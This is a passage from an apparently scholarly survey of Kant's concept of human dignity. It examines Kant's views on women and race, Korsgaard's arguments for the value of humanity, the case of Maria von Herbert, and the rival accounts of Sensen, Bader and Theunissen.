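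Kant's own theory may do better at explaining equality among people who can reason. If dignity depends on the capacity for morality, what matters is whether the moral law applies to someone, and it applies no more to clever people than to others. The brilliant judge and the man with the bus timetable would both do wrong by making a false promise. Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, accordingly gives equal dignity to everyone who has a developed or latent capacity for morality. Self-control also varies, and courts accept that some offenders are only partly responsible for what they did, but we ordinarily blame such offenders less without thinking that they matter less.

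### Kant on women and race

Kant did not always write as if he believed in this equality. In a 1764 book he doubted that women were capable of principles, though he added that few men were either (2:232). In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he classes all women, along with children and servants, as "passive" citizens who may not vote (6:314). He says this does not affect their freedom and equality as human beings. He also says that anyone must be able to work his way up to active citizenship (6:315), but he does not explain how a woman could do so.

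Kant probably believed that women could act on principle. If he had not, his theory would have denied them dignity. When Maria von Herbert wrote to him in despair, he answered with a stern lecture about truthfulness, which would have been pointless if he thought she could not act on it. He seems to have thought that women were persons whom men should govern. That view is objectionable in itself, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every rational being gives the law to itself.

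His remarks about race are worse. In 1764 he repeated David Hume's claim that no African had accomplished anything great in art or science (2:253). In 1788, three years after the *Groundwork*, he wrote that Native Americans were incapable of any culture and ranked them below Africans (8:176). In the same essay he cited with approval a writer who opposed employing freed slaves as paid labourers (8:174). Yet Kant also insisted that all human beings belong to a single species with a common origin. In *Kant on epigenesis, monogenesis and human nature*, Cohen (2006) treats this belief as a foundation of Kant's account of human nature. If Kain is right about predispositions, everyone Kant insulted had the capacity that gives a human being dignity.

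Philosophers disagree about how these views fit together. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that Kant's "persons" were really white men, and that Kant regarded everyone else as something less. Kleingeld, in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* (2007), argues that Kant held both a universal moral principle and a racial hierarchy that contradicted it. She thinks he gave up the hierarchy in the 1790s. Her best evidence is *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where Kant condemns Europeans for counting the inhabitants of conquered lands as nothing, and denounces slavery on the sugar islands (8:358–359).

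Huaping Lu-Adler disputes this account in *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023). She argues that there was no contradiction for Kant to notice, because he could believe both that all human beings share a rational nature and that only white people would develop it far enough to carry human progress forward. He also never publicly retracted what he had written about race, and in 1798 he still referred readers to a book that applied his racial theory (7:320).

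Kleingeld's evidence shows that Kant came to oppose colonial conquest and the slavery he described, but he could have opposed both and still thought the victims inferior. Lu-Adler has the stronger case on whether he did. Her account also fits the idea of a range property uncomfortably well, since someone who puts everybody inside the circle can still rank them by their distance from the centre. Her account is less convincing about 1788. Kant contradicted his own principle that year, whether he noticed or not, by siding with a man who wanted to keep Africans in slavery. If Africans were ends in themselves, he should not have done so, whatever he thought of their talents.

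Mills's reading would defeat the universal claim if Kant's 1785 argument depended on it, but no step of that argument mentions race or sex. Kant was wrong about what women, Africans and Native Americans could do, and once we correct those mistakes, his principle protects them as fully as anyone else. Correcting mistakes does not help the woman who will never reason, because nobody is mistaken about what she can do.

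## Korsgaard's argument that valuing anything means valuing humanity

Kant's 1785 argument gives someone who doubts that morality is real little reason to value rational beings, because its conclusion is conditional. Korsgaard wants an argument that even this doubter would have to accept. She starts from the fact that everyone, doubters included, chooses to do some things rather than others. In her view, nobody can regard a choice as rational without also valuing humanity, by which she means the power to decide rationally what to pursue.

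Korsgaard has published two versions of the argument. She presented the first as an interpretation of Kant in her 1986 paper *Kant's Formula of Humanity*. The second is in her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she called it a "fancy new model" of the first.

### The argument of 1986

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, gives a short summary of the first version. In full, it has seven steps.

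1. Whoever rationally chooses an end takes it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are simply things we want, and they are not good in themselves.
3. Something else must therefore make them good.
4. When we look for what makes them good, we can stop only at our own power of rational choice.
5. Whatever makes everything else good, and needs nothing further to make it good, must itself be unconditionally good.
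6. Each of us must therefore value our own power of rational choice as an end in itself.
7. Other people have the same power, so we must value it in them too.

Suppose a man goes to choir practice. He thinks the practice is good, or he would have stayed at home. Korsgaard thinks singing is good for him because he wants to do it, and not because it is good in itself. But wanting something is not enough to make it good. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, gives the example of people with gout, who crave red meat even though it makes them ill. So the practice must also contribute to the singer's happiness. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that happiness is good only if the happy person deserves it, which requires a good will. A good will needs nothing else to make it good. Korsgaard regards it as the power of rational choice working as it should, and concludes that the singer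 must treat this power as unconditionally good.

Kahn (2017), in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, objects to this last move. Even if choosing well makes things good, it does not follow that the bare power to choose is good. A man who poisons his brother for an inheritance has the power of rational choice, but his choosing the murder does not make it good. The argument would then show at most that a good will is valuable, which is Dean's view, not Korsgaard's. Korsgaard could say that people can choose well only if others leave them free to choose. Kahn replies that the power to choose would then be good only if people used it correctly, so its value would be conditional.

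The word "good" also causes a problem. In 1986 Korsgaard held that an end is good only if everybody could share it, so that one person's achieving it would not prevent others from doing so. Kerstein (2001), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, imagines Fran, who wants to be the only winner of an accordion competition and the first and only wife of her colleague Ron. Nobody else can achieve these ends if she does. She still seems to have reasons to practise the accordion, and Kerstein sees nothing irrational in her thinking so. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, takes "good" to mean only "worth choosing". This makes the first step hard to deny, since it is then true of Fran as well as the singer.

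### Whether Kant made this argument

In *Value without regress* (2006), Jens Timmermann denies that the passage at 4:428 contains any such search for the condition of value. He reads it as a survey of candidates for an objective end, much as Bader does. He also denies that, for Kant, people are special because their choices confer value, and he accuses Korsgaard of blurring moral goodness, such as that of a good will, with the very different non-moral goodness of a pleasant evening of singing.

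The text mostly supports Timmermann, since Kant does not ask there what makes a chosen end good. Even in his 1784 lectures, where he argued that a series of means must stop at something that is itself an end, he did not say that this being's choices make other things good.

Korsgaard's best evidence is Kant's later remark that lawgiving "determines all worth" (4:436). Langton points out that "determines" can mean either "decides" or "discovers". In his lectures on ethics, Kant said that God gives the moral laws but is not their author, since they do not originate in anyone's will. If God cannot make lying a virtue by commanding it, human beings presumably cannot do so by choosing it. *On Kant's idea of humanity as an end in itself* (2016) adds that readers who think the Formula of Humanity rests on a special value struggle to explain why Kant thought it equivalent to the universal-law formula,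 which does not mention value.

But Korsgaard could be wrong about Kant and still have a good argument. The version of 1996 depends much less on his text.

### The argument from practical identity

Korsgaard defines a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself". Being a father, a citizen or a member of a choir can be a practical identity, but having blood group O usually is not. In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) reconstructs the argument that Korsgaard builds on this idea. The argument has six steps when one of its premises is divided in two.

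1. To act, rather than be pushed about by impulses, we must treat some impulse as a reason.
2. An impulse gives us a reason only if it fits one of our practical identities.
3. We could give up any particular identity, so we need a reason to keep it.
4. The only reason that does not come from another such identity is that human beings need some practical identity in order to act at all.
5. This need gives us a reason only if we value ourselves as human beings.
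6. So anyone who acts must value their own humanity.

The singer feels like both staying by the fire and going out. As a member of the choir, he has a reason to go, because the other tenors rely on him. But he could leave the choir. If he asks why he should remain a member, he can't justify it by saying he would otherwise miss practice, since that matters only to members. He may say that he is a churchgoer and the choir sings on Sundays, but he can then ask why he should go on being a churchgoer. Korsgaard thinks he can answer that he must live by some such identity, because without one he would have no reason to do anything. This need comes from his being human, and if he did not value being human, he would have no reason to meet it.

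Stern doubts that the questions have to go back so far. He imagines someone urging a loving son to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time visiting his sick mother. The son knows that a different upbringing might have made him a different man. But the reasons for becoming a trader would appeal only to someone who had already stopped being a loving son, so they give him no cause to doubt his identity.

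Kerstein discusses a rescuer who asks why he should risk his life for others when he could become an entrepreneur and make a fortune. Telling him that he is a rescuer would not help much, because he is asking whether to remain one. Most people never ask whether to go on loving their mothers, and Stern is right that they need not. Korsgaard's argument applies more easily to the rescuer than to a son who loves his mother, but she needs it to apply to everyone who acts.

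Stern therefore prefers a version without the regress. In this version, particular identities matter because they let someone lead a life that contains reasons. Anyone who thinks such a life matters must value leading a rationally structured life, and so must value herself as a rational agent. Stern includes the last step to avoid two bad results. If the argument showed only that I must value *myself*, I might conclude that I am supremely important as the particular person I am. Satan could also use it to prove that he must value his devilish nature, whereas Stern's version requires him to value only his reason.

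Ridge finds the term "practical identity" ambiguous. It can mean a description under which someone values himself, or whatever makes it possible for him to value anything. Being rational is a practical identity in the second sense, but it may not be one in the first. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure must reason about how to produce it, and may value his reason only as a tool for doing so. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Stern quotes, asks why he could not think of having to choose as a burden. People who dread decisions often make them well but still wish they did not have to.

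### Whether the source of value must be valuable

Korsgaard explicitly claimed in 1986 that whatever makes everything else good must itself be good. Langton replies that the sources of good things are often bad. War can produce good poets, and chicken manure can produce good roses. If the gods made things good by loving them, it would be odd for them to conclude that they were therefore good themselves.

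These examples are not quite fair, because manure helps roses to grow but does not make it true that roses are good. In a passage that Langton cites, Wood distinguishes a source of good things from a source of their goodness, and compares a source of goodness to an authority. If I follow a doctor's recommendations because they are hers, I must respect her judgement. But I respect it because she knows things about medicine that are true whether or not she recommends anything. Korsgaard denies that there are such truths about what is good, so Wood's defence is of little use to her.

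Ridge has a better counterexample. Suppose someone believes that things are good only because people desire them. This person can consistently think that desires are bad and that we would be better off without any. Some of the Stoics seem to have held a similar view, and Kant seems to as well when he says that every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations. If desire can make things good without being good itself, we need an argument that rational choice is different.

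Korsgaard no longer relies on the general principle and now argues that valuing a person consists in giving weight to what that person chooses or cares about. A woman who drives across town for a book only because her brother wants it shows that she values her brother. If she makes the same drive because she wants the book herself, and thinks this is reason enough, she shows that she values herself. The singer values himself in the same way when he treats the fact that singing matters to him as a reason to go out in the rain.

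This is a great improvement because it explains what it means to value oneself and does not require the singer to hold any theory about the sources of value. But it works only if he goes because singing matters to *him*. He may instead go because he thinks the music is beautiful and worth singing whether or not anyone cares about it. The legal philosopher Donald Regan defended this kind of view in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). He thought, for example, that knowledge may be valuable in itself, which makes it rational to seek it. On this view, choosing a good thing is a response to its value and does not make it valuable.

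Korsgaard once described a mountain climber who says she climbs for the wide views and the challenge of overcoming fear. The climber does not think climbing is good merely because she wants to do it. Ridge notes that this description fits badly with the first stage of Korsgaard's regress argument, in which things are good because we choose them.

Korsgaard rejects Regan's kind of view partly because she doubts that we could detect values that exist apart from us. As Kahn explains her view, there are no Geiger counters for goodness. Korsgaard also thinks that someone who calls a thing valuable in itself has refused to say why it matters. That complaint is reasonable, but her own explanation also has to stop somewhere, and someone who believes in the value of knowledge may ask why she is entitled to stop at rational choice.

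Ridge adds that we can reject such values without accepting that choice creates them. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks that moral statements mainly express attitudes and do not describe a special part of reality. Someone who agrees with him can say that music is worth singing whether or not anyone chooses it, meaning that she favours people singing it whatever they prefer. Her statement does not require a strange, undetectable property. Korsgaard can still argue that her account of value is better than Blackburn's, but the faults in Moore's account are not enough to prove this.

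### Maria von Herbert

Korsgaard has also changed her mind about how humanity gets its value. In 1986 she was inclined to think that it had something like intrinsic value. Later she decided that people confer all value, including their own. This removed the inconsistency of saying that things are good only if someone values them, and then concluding that humanity is good whether anyone values it or not. Ridge compares this inconsistency to one in a familiar argument for God, which starts from the premise that everything has a cause and concludes that there must be a first cause without one.

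The new view raises the question of what happens to people who stop valuing themselves. Langton answers with the case of Maria von Herbert, whose letters show how she came to value nothing. In August 1791 she told Kant that she had lost the man who was her only reason for living, and that everything else seemed to her like cheap trinkets. She wrote that she would have killed herself if she had not read so much of his work. But she had also read about the categorical imperative, and wrote that "it doesn't help a bit". Kant replied with a lecture on truthfulness and did not discuss suicide.

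Herbert wrote again in January 1793. She now found the demands of morality too easy and would gladly have done twice as much. She had given up science and the arts because she did not think she had the genius to advance them. Each day interested her only because it brought her closer to death. She asked Kant to consider her wish "to shorten this pointless life", since her idea of morality did not address it, or else to give her something to drive the emptiness out of her soul. He did not answer this letter. She killed herself in 1803.

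Langton argues that if human beings have value only because they value themselves, then Herbert had lost her value and was right to think she did not matter. Korsgaard comes close to accepting this. In *The Sources of Normativity* she discusses people who kill themselves because they feel worthless and can find no value in anything. She thinks it is hard to say that such a person does wrong, since "he has violated no value in which he still believes", although she adds that the rest of us feel betrayed. Langton thinks Kant would have told Herbert that her dignity did not depend on her valuing anything, including herself.

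Korsgaard could reply that Herbert had not stopped valuing herself. She still wrote letters, hoped for an answer and wanted the emptiness to end, and people who want relief from their own suffering treat that suffering as important. Kant seems to have thought that people cannot help valuing their own happiness at least a little. Langton answers that Herbert's worth would still depend on her valuing herself, even if that condition luckily always held. It is also hard to believe that she would have been worth less if she had been too depressed to write.

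A better reply is that, if the argument succeeds, all of us must value humanity in everyone. Kant and everyone else then had a duty to treat Herbert as an end in herself, despite her despair and whatever she thought of her own worth. This is most of what we want to say about her, but her worth would still depend on what other valuers are committed to, whereas Langton wants it to depend on nobody. And if I need not value anyone's humanity but my own, Korsgaard cannot give this reply.

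### Why I could not value only my own humanity

In 1996 Korsgaard admitted that an egoist's principle of always promoting her own interests is general enough to count as a law for her own will. She therefore needed a separate argument that valuing my own humanity commits me to valuing yours. She adapted Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. In her view, there can't be purely private reasons either, so others must be able to share my reasons.

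Stern reports that critics dismissed this part of the argument more brusquely than any other. The British philosopher John Skorupski objected that we can understand an egoist's reasons, so they are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Ridge makes the same point with the example of a mountain climber. She can explain to me why she wants to reach the summit, and I can see that I would want the same in her place, but it does not follow that I have any reason to help her reach it.

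Korsgaard answers the egoist by distinguishing two ways of valuing humanity. One is to regard it as a valuable property, as someone might regard their own intelligence, solving mathematical problems to develop it and avoiding drugs that would damage it, without caring about anyone else's. The other is to regard humanity as giving people a standing, as citizenship does. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, and you are a citizen too, it makes no sense for me to claim that citizenship gives a vote to me but not to you.

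On Korsgaard's reading, Kant thinks our humanity makes us legislators in the realm of ends. When the singer treats choir practice as good because he has chosen it, he uses his standing as a legislator, and he cannot claim that standing for himself while denying it to others with the same humanity. She thinks this explains what Kant meant at 4:429 by saying that others regard themselves as ends "on the same rational ground". This standing also explains why the singer takes choir practice to be good. If his humanity were only a valuable property, like a fine voice, his choosing things would not make them any better.

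The comparison also fits many of Kant's examples. Forcing someone is like taking away his vote, and coercing or deceiving him is like tampering with his ballot. Developing our talents is like becoming a well-informed voter, and staying sober is like not going drunk to the polls. But the comparison does not support Kant's absolute ban on suicide, which Korsgaard does not defend. If people have the standing to make things good by choosing them, it is unclear why they could not choose their own death, provided they broke no other duty.

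Citizenship differs from humanity in that I have a right to vote because a state already exists, with laws that cover you as well as me. The egoist denies that anything similar exists for human beings as such. She can say that her humanity gives her a reason to pursue her own ends, and yours gives you a reason to pursue yours. She applies the same principle to both of us, just as a father can say that every parent has a special reason to buy toys for his or her own child without thereby acquiring a reason to buy toys for mine.

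Korsgaard answers that when we pursue our ends, we also expect other people not to interfere, and even to help when we are in need, so we make a claim on them that they could equally make on us. Almost everyone does this. If someone locked the singer in his house for fun, he would think that the person had wronged him, not just that his evening had gone badly. But a completely consistent egoist could live like a chess player, who tries hard to win but does not think his opponent owes him the game. Korsgaard's argument gives such an egoist no reason to value anybody else, though probably very few people can live this way. Her comparison works against people who demand respect and refuse to give it, which includes most of those we would want to convince.

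The argument also starts from choice, so it does not directly cover an adult who has never been able to weigh reasons. Korsgaard's recent work extends the argument to such people, and to other animals, by claiming that we also value ourselves as beings for whom things can be good or bad.

### What we must believe and what is true

Even if everyone who makes choices must value humanity, humanity might still not be valuable. A human life may be, as David Hume wrote, "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". A climber lost in a storm may be able to keep walking only if she believes she will survive, but that does not mean she will. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a general objection of this kind to arguments that begin with something we cannot help doing. He thought they usually show only what we must believe in order to do it.

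Stern thinks Korsgaard can accept all of this, because she never meant to show that the universe cares about us. She compares value with colour. A surgeon who opened someone's skull would not find the colours that person sees, but that is no reason to stop calling tomatoes red. Value, similarly, appears only to someone deciding what to do. "If you think reasons and values are unreal, go and make a choice," she writes. Gibbard agrees with her on this point, arguing that asking whether to believe that humanity is valuable is the same as asking whether to value it, so there is no further fact that the believer could be wrong about.

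This answers the comparison with the climber. Her survival depends on the weather and her strength, but Korsgaard denies that anything similar could make our belief in human worth false. The answer works only if Korsgaard is right to reject independent values, a rejection Stern grants for the sake of argument. If Regan is right that some things are valuable whatever we think of them, we may all have to believe in our own importance and still be mistaken.

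### The reconstruction of 2025

Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, tries to defend Korsgaard's view against Langton, Paul Guyer and the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. Sangiovanni says that Korsgaard confuses what valuing is with what makes things valuable. We may value something by endorsing it after reflection, but this does not show that our endorsement, or our capacity for it, is valuable. The singer can think that practice is good because it improves his voice, without mentioning his capacity to endorse it.

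Guyer asks why anyone should care about being a rational agent. If Korsgaard answers that being one is valuable, she has assumed a basic value that nobody conferred. He would rather say openly that freedom has absolute value. He also objects that even if people create values by choosing, this does not explain why their choices must leave room for other people's, unless we build morality into the idea of rational choice.

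Erkan begins with Langton's suggestion that the value people confer on themselves need not come from outside them. If Maria von Herbert had been the only person in the universe and had valued herself, she would still have had this value, so it would pass Moore's isolation test. Langton concludes that a value can be intrinsic and still depend on a condition. This removes the apparent paradox in Korsgaard's later view, although Langton rejects that view because it makes our worth conditional.

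Erkan then describes how individual valuing becomes shared. Someone who acts for a reason is committed to treating it as a reason in similar situations; otherwise she is only following a whim. Over time such reasons form the long-term commitments that make up a life, and most of these involve other people. The singer's commitment to his choir makes sense only because the others recognise it and have made the same commitment. Erkan thinks values thereby become objective within a community whose members recognise one another as having the same abilities. Erkan relies on the process of rational reflection to stop Guyer's regress.

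This is a believable account of how a choir, or a society, comes to have values in common. It is less successful as a reply to the critics. Erkan says that our powers of choice have an original authority, and concedes that this authority gives them "inherent status-value". But Sangiovanni and Guyer asked why we should believe that these powers have any such value. Erkan also accepts that a despondent person who takes her life violates no value she holds, and that a society consisting only of such people would contain no values. Langton offered that kind of consequence as a reason to reject the theory.

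Shared valuing also gives weak protection to people whom a community agrees to despise. Erkan says that domination and bigotry compromise autonomy if they prevent people from exercising socially shared values. But if nearly everyone in a town believes that a minority does not count, we would want to say that the majority is wrong, not only that it stops the minority from exercising shared values. Korsgaard's comparison with citizenship handles this case better, because it gives every rational being the same standing whether or not their neighbours recognise it.

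The most vulnerable premise in the original argument is therefore the fifth, that whatever makes other things good must itself be good. Langton, Ridge and Sangiovanni all attack it or a very similar claim, and Erkan's reconstruction ends up being circular. Korsgaard's denial that anything is good in itself is also disputed, but she at least has serious arguments for it. She was right to replace the fifth premise with a claim about what it means to value a person. In the new version, the hardest step is from my standing to yours, and it depends on whether I claim anything from you.

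## Whether dignity is a value, a status or a relation

Korsgaard thinks that people have worth because rational beings are committed to valuing them, as a banknote is worth something only because shops accept it. Most readers of Kant assume the opposite order, that we must respect people because they have worth, as people drink water because it quenches thirst, which it would do whatever they preferred to drink.

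Oliver Sensen thinks that, for Kant, people have dignity because reason requires everyone to respect them, rather than the other way round. The requirement holds even where nobody obeys it, so people could not abolish human worth by ceasing to respect one another. They apparently could if that worth depended on actual respect, as a banknote's value depends on people accepting it.

### Dignity as elevation

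In *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, Sensen (2009) examined every passage where Kant uses the word "dignity". He thinks scholars have relied too heavily on a few passages in the *Groundwork* when they conclude that dignity is an absolute inner value that every human being possesses. Elsewhere, Kant writes of the dignity of a monarch. Baiasu, in *Dignity, Law and Value*, mentions two more of Sensen's examples, the dignity of a teacher and the dignity of mathematics, though nobody supposes Kant thought mathematics was an end in itself.

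Sensen concludes that dignity in Kant means elevation, the standing of one thing above another, and that the context shows which thing is elevated, above what, and why. A monarch stands above his subjects because he rules them, and humanity stands above the rest of nature because it is free. In the passage about price and dignity, Sensen takes Kant to mean that morality stands above every other way of choosing because it is the only one we should value unconditionally. On this reading, Kant's idea of dignity is much closer to Cicero's than most readers have thought.

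Kant also used the word unevenly. As von der Pfordten observes, he discusses human dignity in the *Groundwork* and in the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, but not in the part on law or in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Its absence from the second *Critique* shows only that Kant didn't need the word, not that dignity wasn't the foundation of his ethics. Just before the Formula of Humanity, he writes of something whose existence has "absolute worth" (4:428), and he could have based respect on that worth without calling it dignity.

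### Respect as a command of reason

Sensen (2011), in *Kant on Human Dignity*, argues that Kant could not have based respect on any value. Baiasu sets out the reasoning. If we had to respect people because of a value in them, we would need a way to detect it. The senses show us a person's height and hair colour but not her worth. Feelings might reveal worth, but they differ from one person to another, so they could not support a law for everyone. Once we had found the value, we would also need a reason to act on it. Kant calls a will heteronomous if it takes its law from anything other than its own reason, and Sensen thinks that a morality founded on value would make every will heteronomous. He concludes that the moral law comes before value, and that to call something valuable is to say that reason requires us to value it.

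This argument leaves out the possibility that reason itself detects worth, as it grasps a mathematical proof. Sensen can still ask why we should act on a worth known in this way, but a sceptic can ask the same about a command of reason. Sensen answers that the law interests us because it is valid, and is valid because its source is not external to us. Baiasu doubts that this would move a hardened scoundrel, who wants to know why he should put this law before his inclinations.

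Kant's texts give some support to each side. Sensen can cite the remark that nothing has any worth except what the law assigns to it (4:436). But Kant also says that the ground of the moral principle is that "rational nature exists as an end in itself" (4:429), which seems to put the standing of persons before the law. Sensen replies that "end in itself" is a description here, meaning that human beings are free and that external causes do not completely determine what they do. Freedom makes a moral law possible, so it can ground the law without being a value.

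Baiasu objects that freedom, described so neutrally, is not enough to identify the moral law, since a swindler is also free and acts on maxims. If the idea of an end in itself already excludes the swindler's maxims, it contains a standard of right and wrong and is not just a description. If it does not exclude them, nobody could derive the moral law from it, although Kant says that the law comes from the idea of "what is necessarily an end for everyone" (4:428). Sensen could answer that a plain fact can make a law apply without containing the law, just as driving makes the traffic rules apply to someone. This reply is good but fits Kant's phrase badly, because something that is necessarily an end for everyone is already binding on everyone.

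### Other replies to Sensen

Schönecker (2015), in *Bemerkungen zu Oliver Sensen, Kant on Human Dignity, Chapter 1*, objects that standing above something depends on a property that the higher thing has in itself. A mountain is higher than a hill because of the height of each. Sensen's example of a monarch suggests that this is not always so, since the law can raise a man above his subjects whatever he is like. For humanity, though, Sensen names freedom as the underlying property, so the dispute is about whether freedom is itself a kind of worth. Schönecker thinks it is wrong to treat freedom as a neutral fact. He also complains that Sensen refutes an obviously false view, that Kant believed in a value independent of the moral law. Someone can think that persons have absolute worth because they give themselves this law, and that worth would depend on the law.

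Kumar examines Kant's claim that without morality no rational being could be an end in itself (4:435). Sensen takes this to show that human dignity comes from morality. But a necessary condition may not be sufficient. A country may require voters to be eighteen, for example, without letting every eighteen-year-old tourist vote. Kumar also cites Kant's statement that persons have dignity because they give the law, and are subject to it only because they give it (4:440). Kumar himself holds that the dignity of the law and the dignity of human beings support each other.

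Similarly, Baiasu proposes that the moral law and moral goodness depend on each other as the ideas of parent and child do. Nobody can be a parent without a child or a child without a parent, so we may start with either. This would explain why Kant sometimes starts with the law and sometimes with the end in itself. But it does not help someone who asks why she should respect her neighbour, just as a person who understands neither "parent" nor "child" learns little from hearing that each implies the other.

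In *Kant on Human Dignity reconsidered*, Sensen replies to his critics and keeps his main claim, that the requirement to respect others rests on an a priori law, which does not depend on experience. He concedes two points about the older tradition in which he places Kant. He no longer believes that it always connected dignity with duties to oneself, a connection Bacin had disputed by appealing to Pufendorf. He also grants that people have often used dignity as a plausible but incomplete shorthand for why we should respect others.

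Sensen's case is strongest on the word "dignity", which Kant clearly uses for rank in many places, and weaker on worth. Kant glosses dignity as an "unconditioned, incomparable worth" (4:436), which Sensen has to read as meaning only that reason requires us to value something unconditionally. That reading is possible, but if it were right, we would expect Kant to say that persons are ends in themselves because the law protects them, and at 4:429 he says nearly the reverse.

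### Bader on dignity as a status

Bader also denies that dignity is a value, but he gives it a larger role than Sensen does. Kant requires people to act on maxims that could be universal laws, and Bader points out that "universal" is incomplete until we know whom it covers. A man who wants to reach a high shelf may stand on a crate but not on a sleeping traveller, even though his maxim, to stand on whatever is nearest, is the same in both cases. He has to ask whether the traveller could act on it too, but not whether the crate could. On Bader's account, dignity is the status of being someone about whom everyone has to ask this question, which makes it something like membership.

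On the question about order, Bader argues that reason, not dignity, explains why maxims must be universal. Dignity explains why my maxims must be universal in relation to you, and you have dignity because you are capable of acting morally. Just as the laws of motion would apply to nothing if there were no matter, he says, the moral law would bind nobody if there were no beings with dignity. He thinks this is what Kant means in calling the end in itself the ground of the law.

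This comparison with matter makes the ground rather weak, since matter gives nobody a reason to do anything. Kant introduces the ground alongside the ends that ground hypothetical imperatives (4:428), and those ends do give people reasons to act. Bader replies that an end in itself must work differently, since it is not a goal that anyone acts to achieve. He is right about the difference, but many readers will still expect the traveller himself to be the reason not to stand on him.

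### Why Bader thinks persons cannot be good

Bader's reading depends partly on Kant's theory of the good in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Kant says there that the objects of practical reason are effects we can produce through freedom (5:57). Bader infers that only states of affairs can be good, because only they are things to bring about. For each of us, two states of affairs, being happy and having a good will, are good in themselves. On this theory it is good that Anna is happy, but Anna herself is not something to bring about, so it makes no sense to call her good in the same way.

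Kant also reverses the order between goodness and law when he turns from prudence to morality (5:62–63). Saving for old age is prudent because a comfortable old age is good. In morality, something is good because the law requires us to bring it about. If the law were founded on the worth of persons, Kant would be treating morality like prudence.

These are good reasons not to attribute a theory of valuable persons to Kant, but they do less to settle whether persons are in fact valuable. We ordinarily value paintings and friends themselves, not just states of affairs that involve them. Someone who thinks Kant's theory of the good was too narrow can accept everything Bader says about the text and still hold that persons have value.

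### Whether one value could ground two duties

Bader also argues that no single value could support both the duty not to use people and the duty to help them. This argument depends less closely on Kant's definition of the good.

1. The duty not to use people tells us to respect something.
2. The duty to help them tells us to promote something.
3. We can respect only what already exists, and promote only states of affairs that we might bring about.
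4. Nothing is both an existing thing and a state of affairs.
5. So no single value can call for both respect and promotion.

If we had to promote the value of humanity, we would have to help others at every opportunity, whether or not they were in need. But Kant's duty to help concerns people in need, and it leaves us some freedom to decide when to help. Having to promote the value would also permit trade-offs between persons. If we only had to respect this value, we would have no duty to help.

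The fifth step does not follow. Suppose a father refuses to read his daughter's diary and also pays for her swimming lessons. He respects his daughter, and he promotes her being able to swim. He does both for her sake, so the same worth explains both, even though he responds to a person in one case and to a state of affairs in the other. Her being able to swim also has a value of its own, as Bader could reply, but the father cares about it because he cares about her.

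Bader's own account also derives both duties, to act and to refrain, from a single source, the status of persons. He denies that the Formula of Humanity has two halves. Suppose a man who is late for work follows a rule of never stopping for strangers, and passes someone who has fallen through the ice. If the rule could not be universal among people with dignity, he must make an exception to it. Because his rule is to do nothing, the exception is a duty to act. If the rule were instead to do something, such as borrow money on false promises, the exception would be a duty to refrain.

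Bader's account is neat, but it revives Schopenhauer's objection that a man sure enough of his own strength could will a world without help. The Formula of Humanity seemed to avoid this objection, because the person in the water is an end in himself. If being an end in himself only means that others include him when they universalise their maxims, Bader can't use that reply and has to show in some other way that the strong man's rule could not be universal.

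### Theunissen on being good for oneself

Sensen and Bader agree that Kant's dignity is unlike the value of a meal or a book. The philosopher Nandi Theunissen argued in *The Value of Humanity* (2020) that human beings have value of that ordinary kind. Like Schopenhauer, she thinks all worth is worth for someone, but she thinks this is enough to support Kant's rule against treating people as mere means.

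In *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, Theunissen (2023) holds that whatever is good is or can be good for someone, and that being good for someone includes more than being useful. A novel may give a reader a topic for a dinner party, but it may also enrich her imagination, which is a benefit that is not a means to anything else. Theunissen believes that such benefits depend on what human beings are like, not just on what they want.

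Theunissen proposes that people are valuable because they can be good for themselves. She agrees that they are also good for one another, as a nurse is good for her patients, but thinks this cannot be the basic explanation of their value, because a person's worth would then depend on her part in other people's lives. A woman who makes philosophy one of her main pursuits, for example, will go to a conference on a Sunday morning instead of staying in bed. By valuing things in this way, people use their minds and feelings and build lives that are good for them. The capacity to value things is therefore valuable because using it is part of living well, which is good for the person who does it.

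Theunissen holds that a poisoner who loves killing keeps his worth, because people who value the wrong things can still value better ones. She also denies that enjoying cruelty is good for anyone, which would mean that he doesn't owe his worth to his love of killing. Her evidence is a more ordinary case, the friend who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he would take a real interest in us, partly for his own sake, because he is missing the pleasure of friendship. This is persuasive about friendship but less so about a poisoner who is charming to everyone except his brother, and Theunissen says she has only outlined an answer.

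### What Theunissen changed in 2023

Velleman and Raz argue that what is good for people matters only because people matter. They conclude that the worth of people must be of a different kind, or the explanation would never end. In 2020 Theunissen accepted the first claim but denied the second. As Kraut (2020) explains in *The Value of Humanity, by L. Nandi Theunissen*, the explanation can be circular on Theunissen's view. One person may have value because she benefits a second, who has value because he benefits the first. A person may also have value because she benefits herself.

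Kraut objected that this requires us to establish a creature's worth before we help it. If an animal is trapped in agony under a fallen tree, the way its pain feels already gives us reason to lift the tree.

By 2023 Theunissen had given up the claim that other goods depend on our worth, after the philosopher Kenneth Walden told her that it conceded too much to her opponents. She now thinks that only instrumental value depends on something further. Lying about an election result may help white nationalists, but nobody has a reason to lie for that purpose, because their cause is not good. But when a novel enriches its reader, the enrichment fully explains why reading it is worthwhile.

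This largely answers Kraut, since the animal's pain can now matter without any prior worth. But it leaves less for human worth to explain. If a man's hunger already gives me a reason to feed him, I do not need to add that he is valuable. His worth may still explain why I should not take over his life for his own good, since he is the one who can make it go well by caring about things. Theunissen says we should protect other people's capacity to value and support them in using it. If she is right, one value calls for both respect and promotion, which Bader thought impossible.

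### Whether such worth is unconditional

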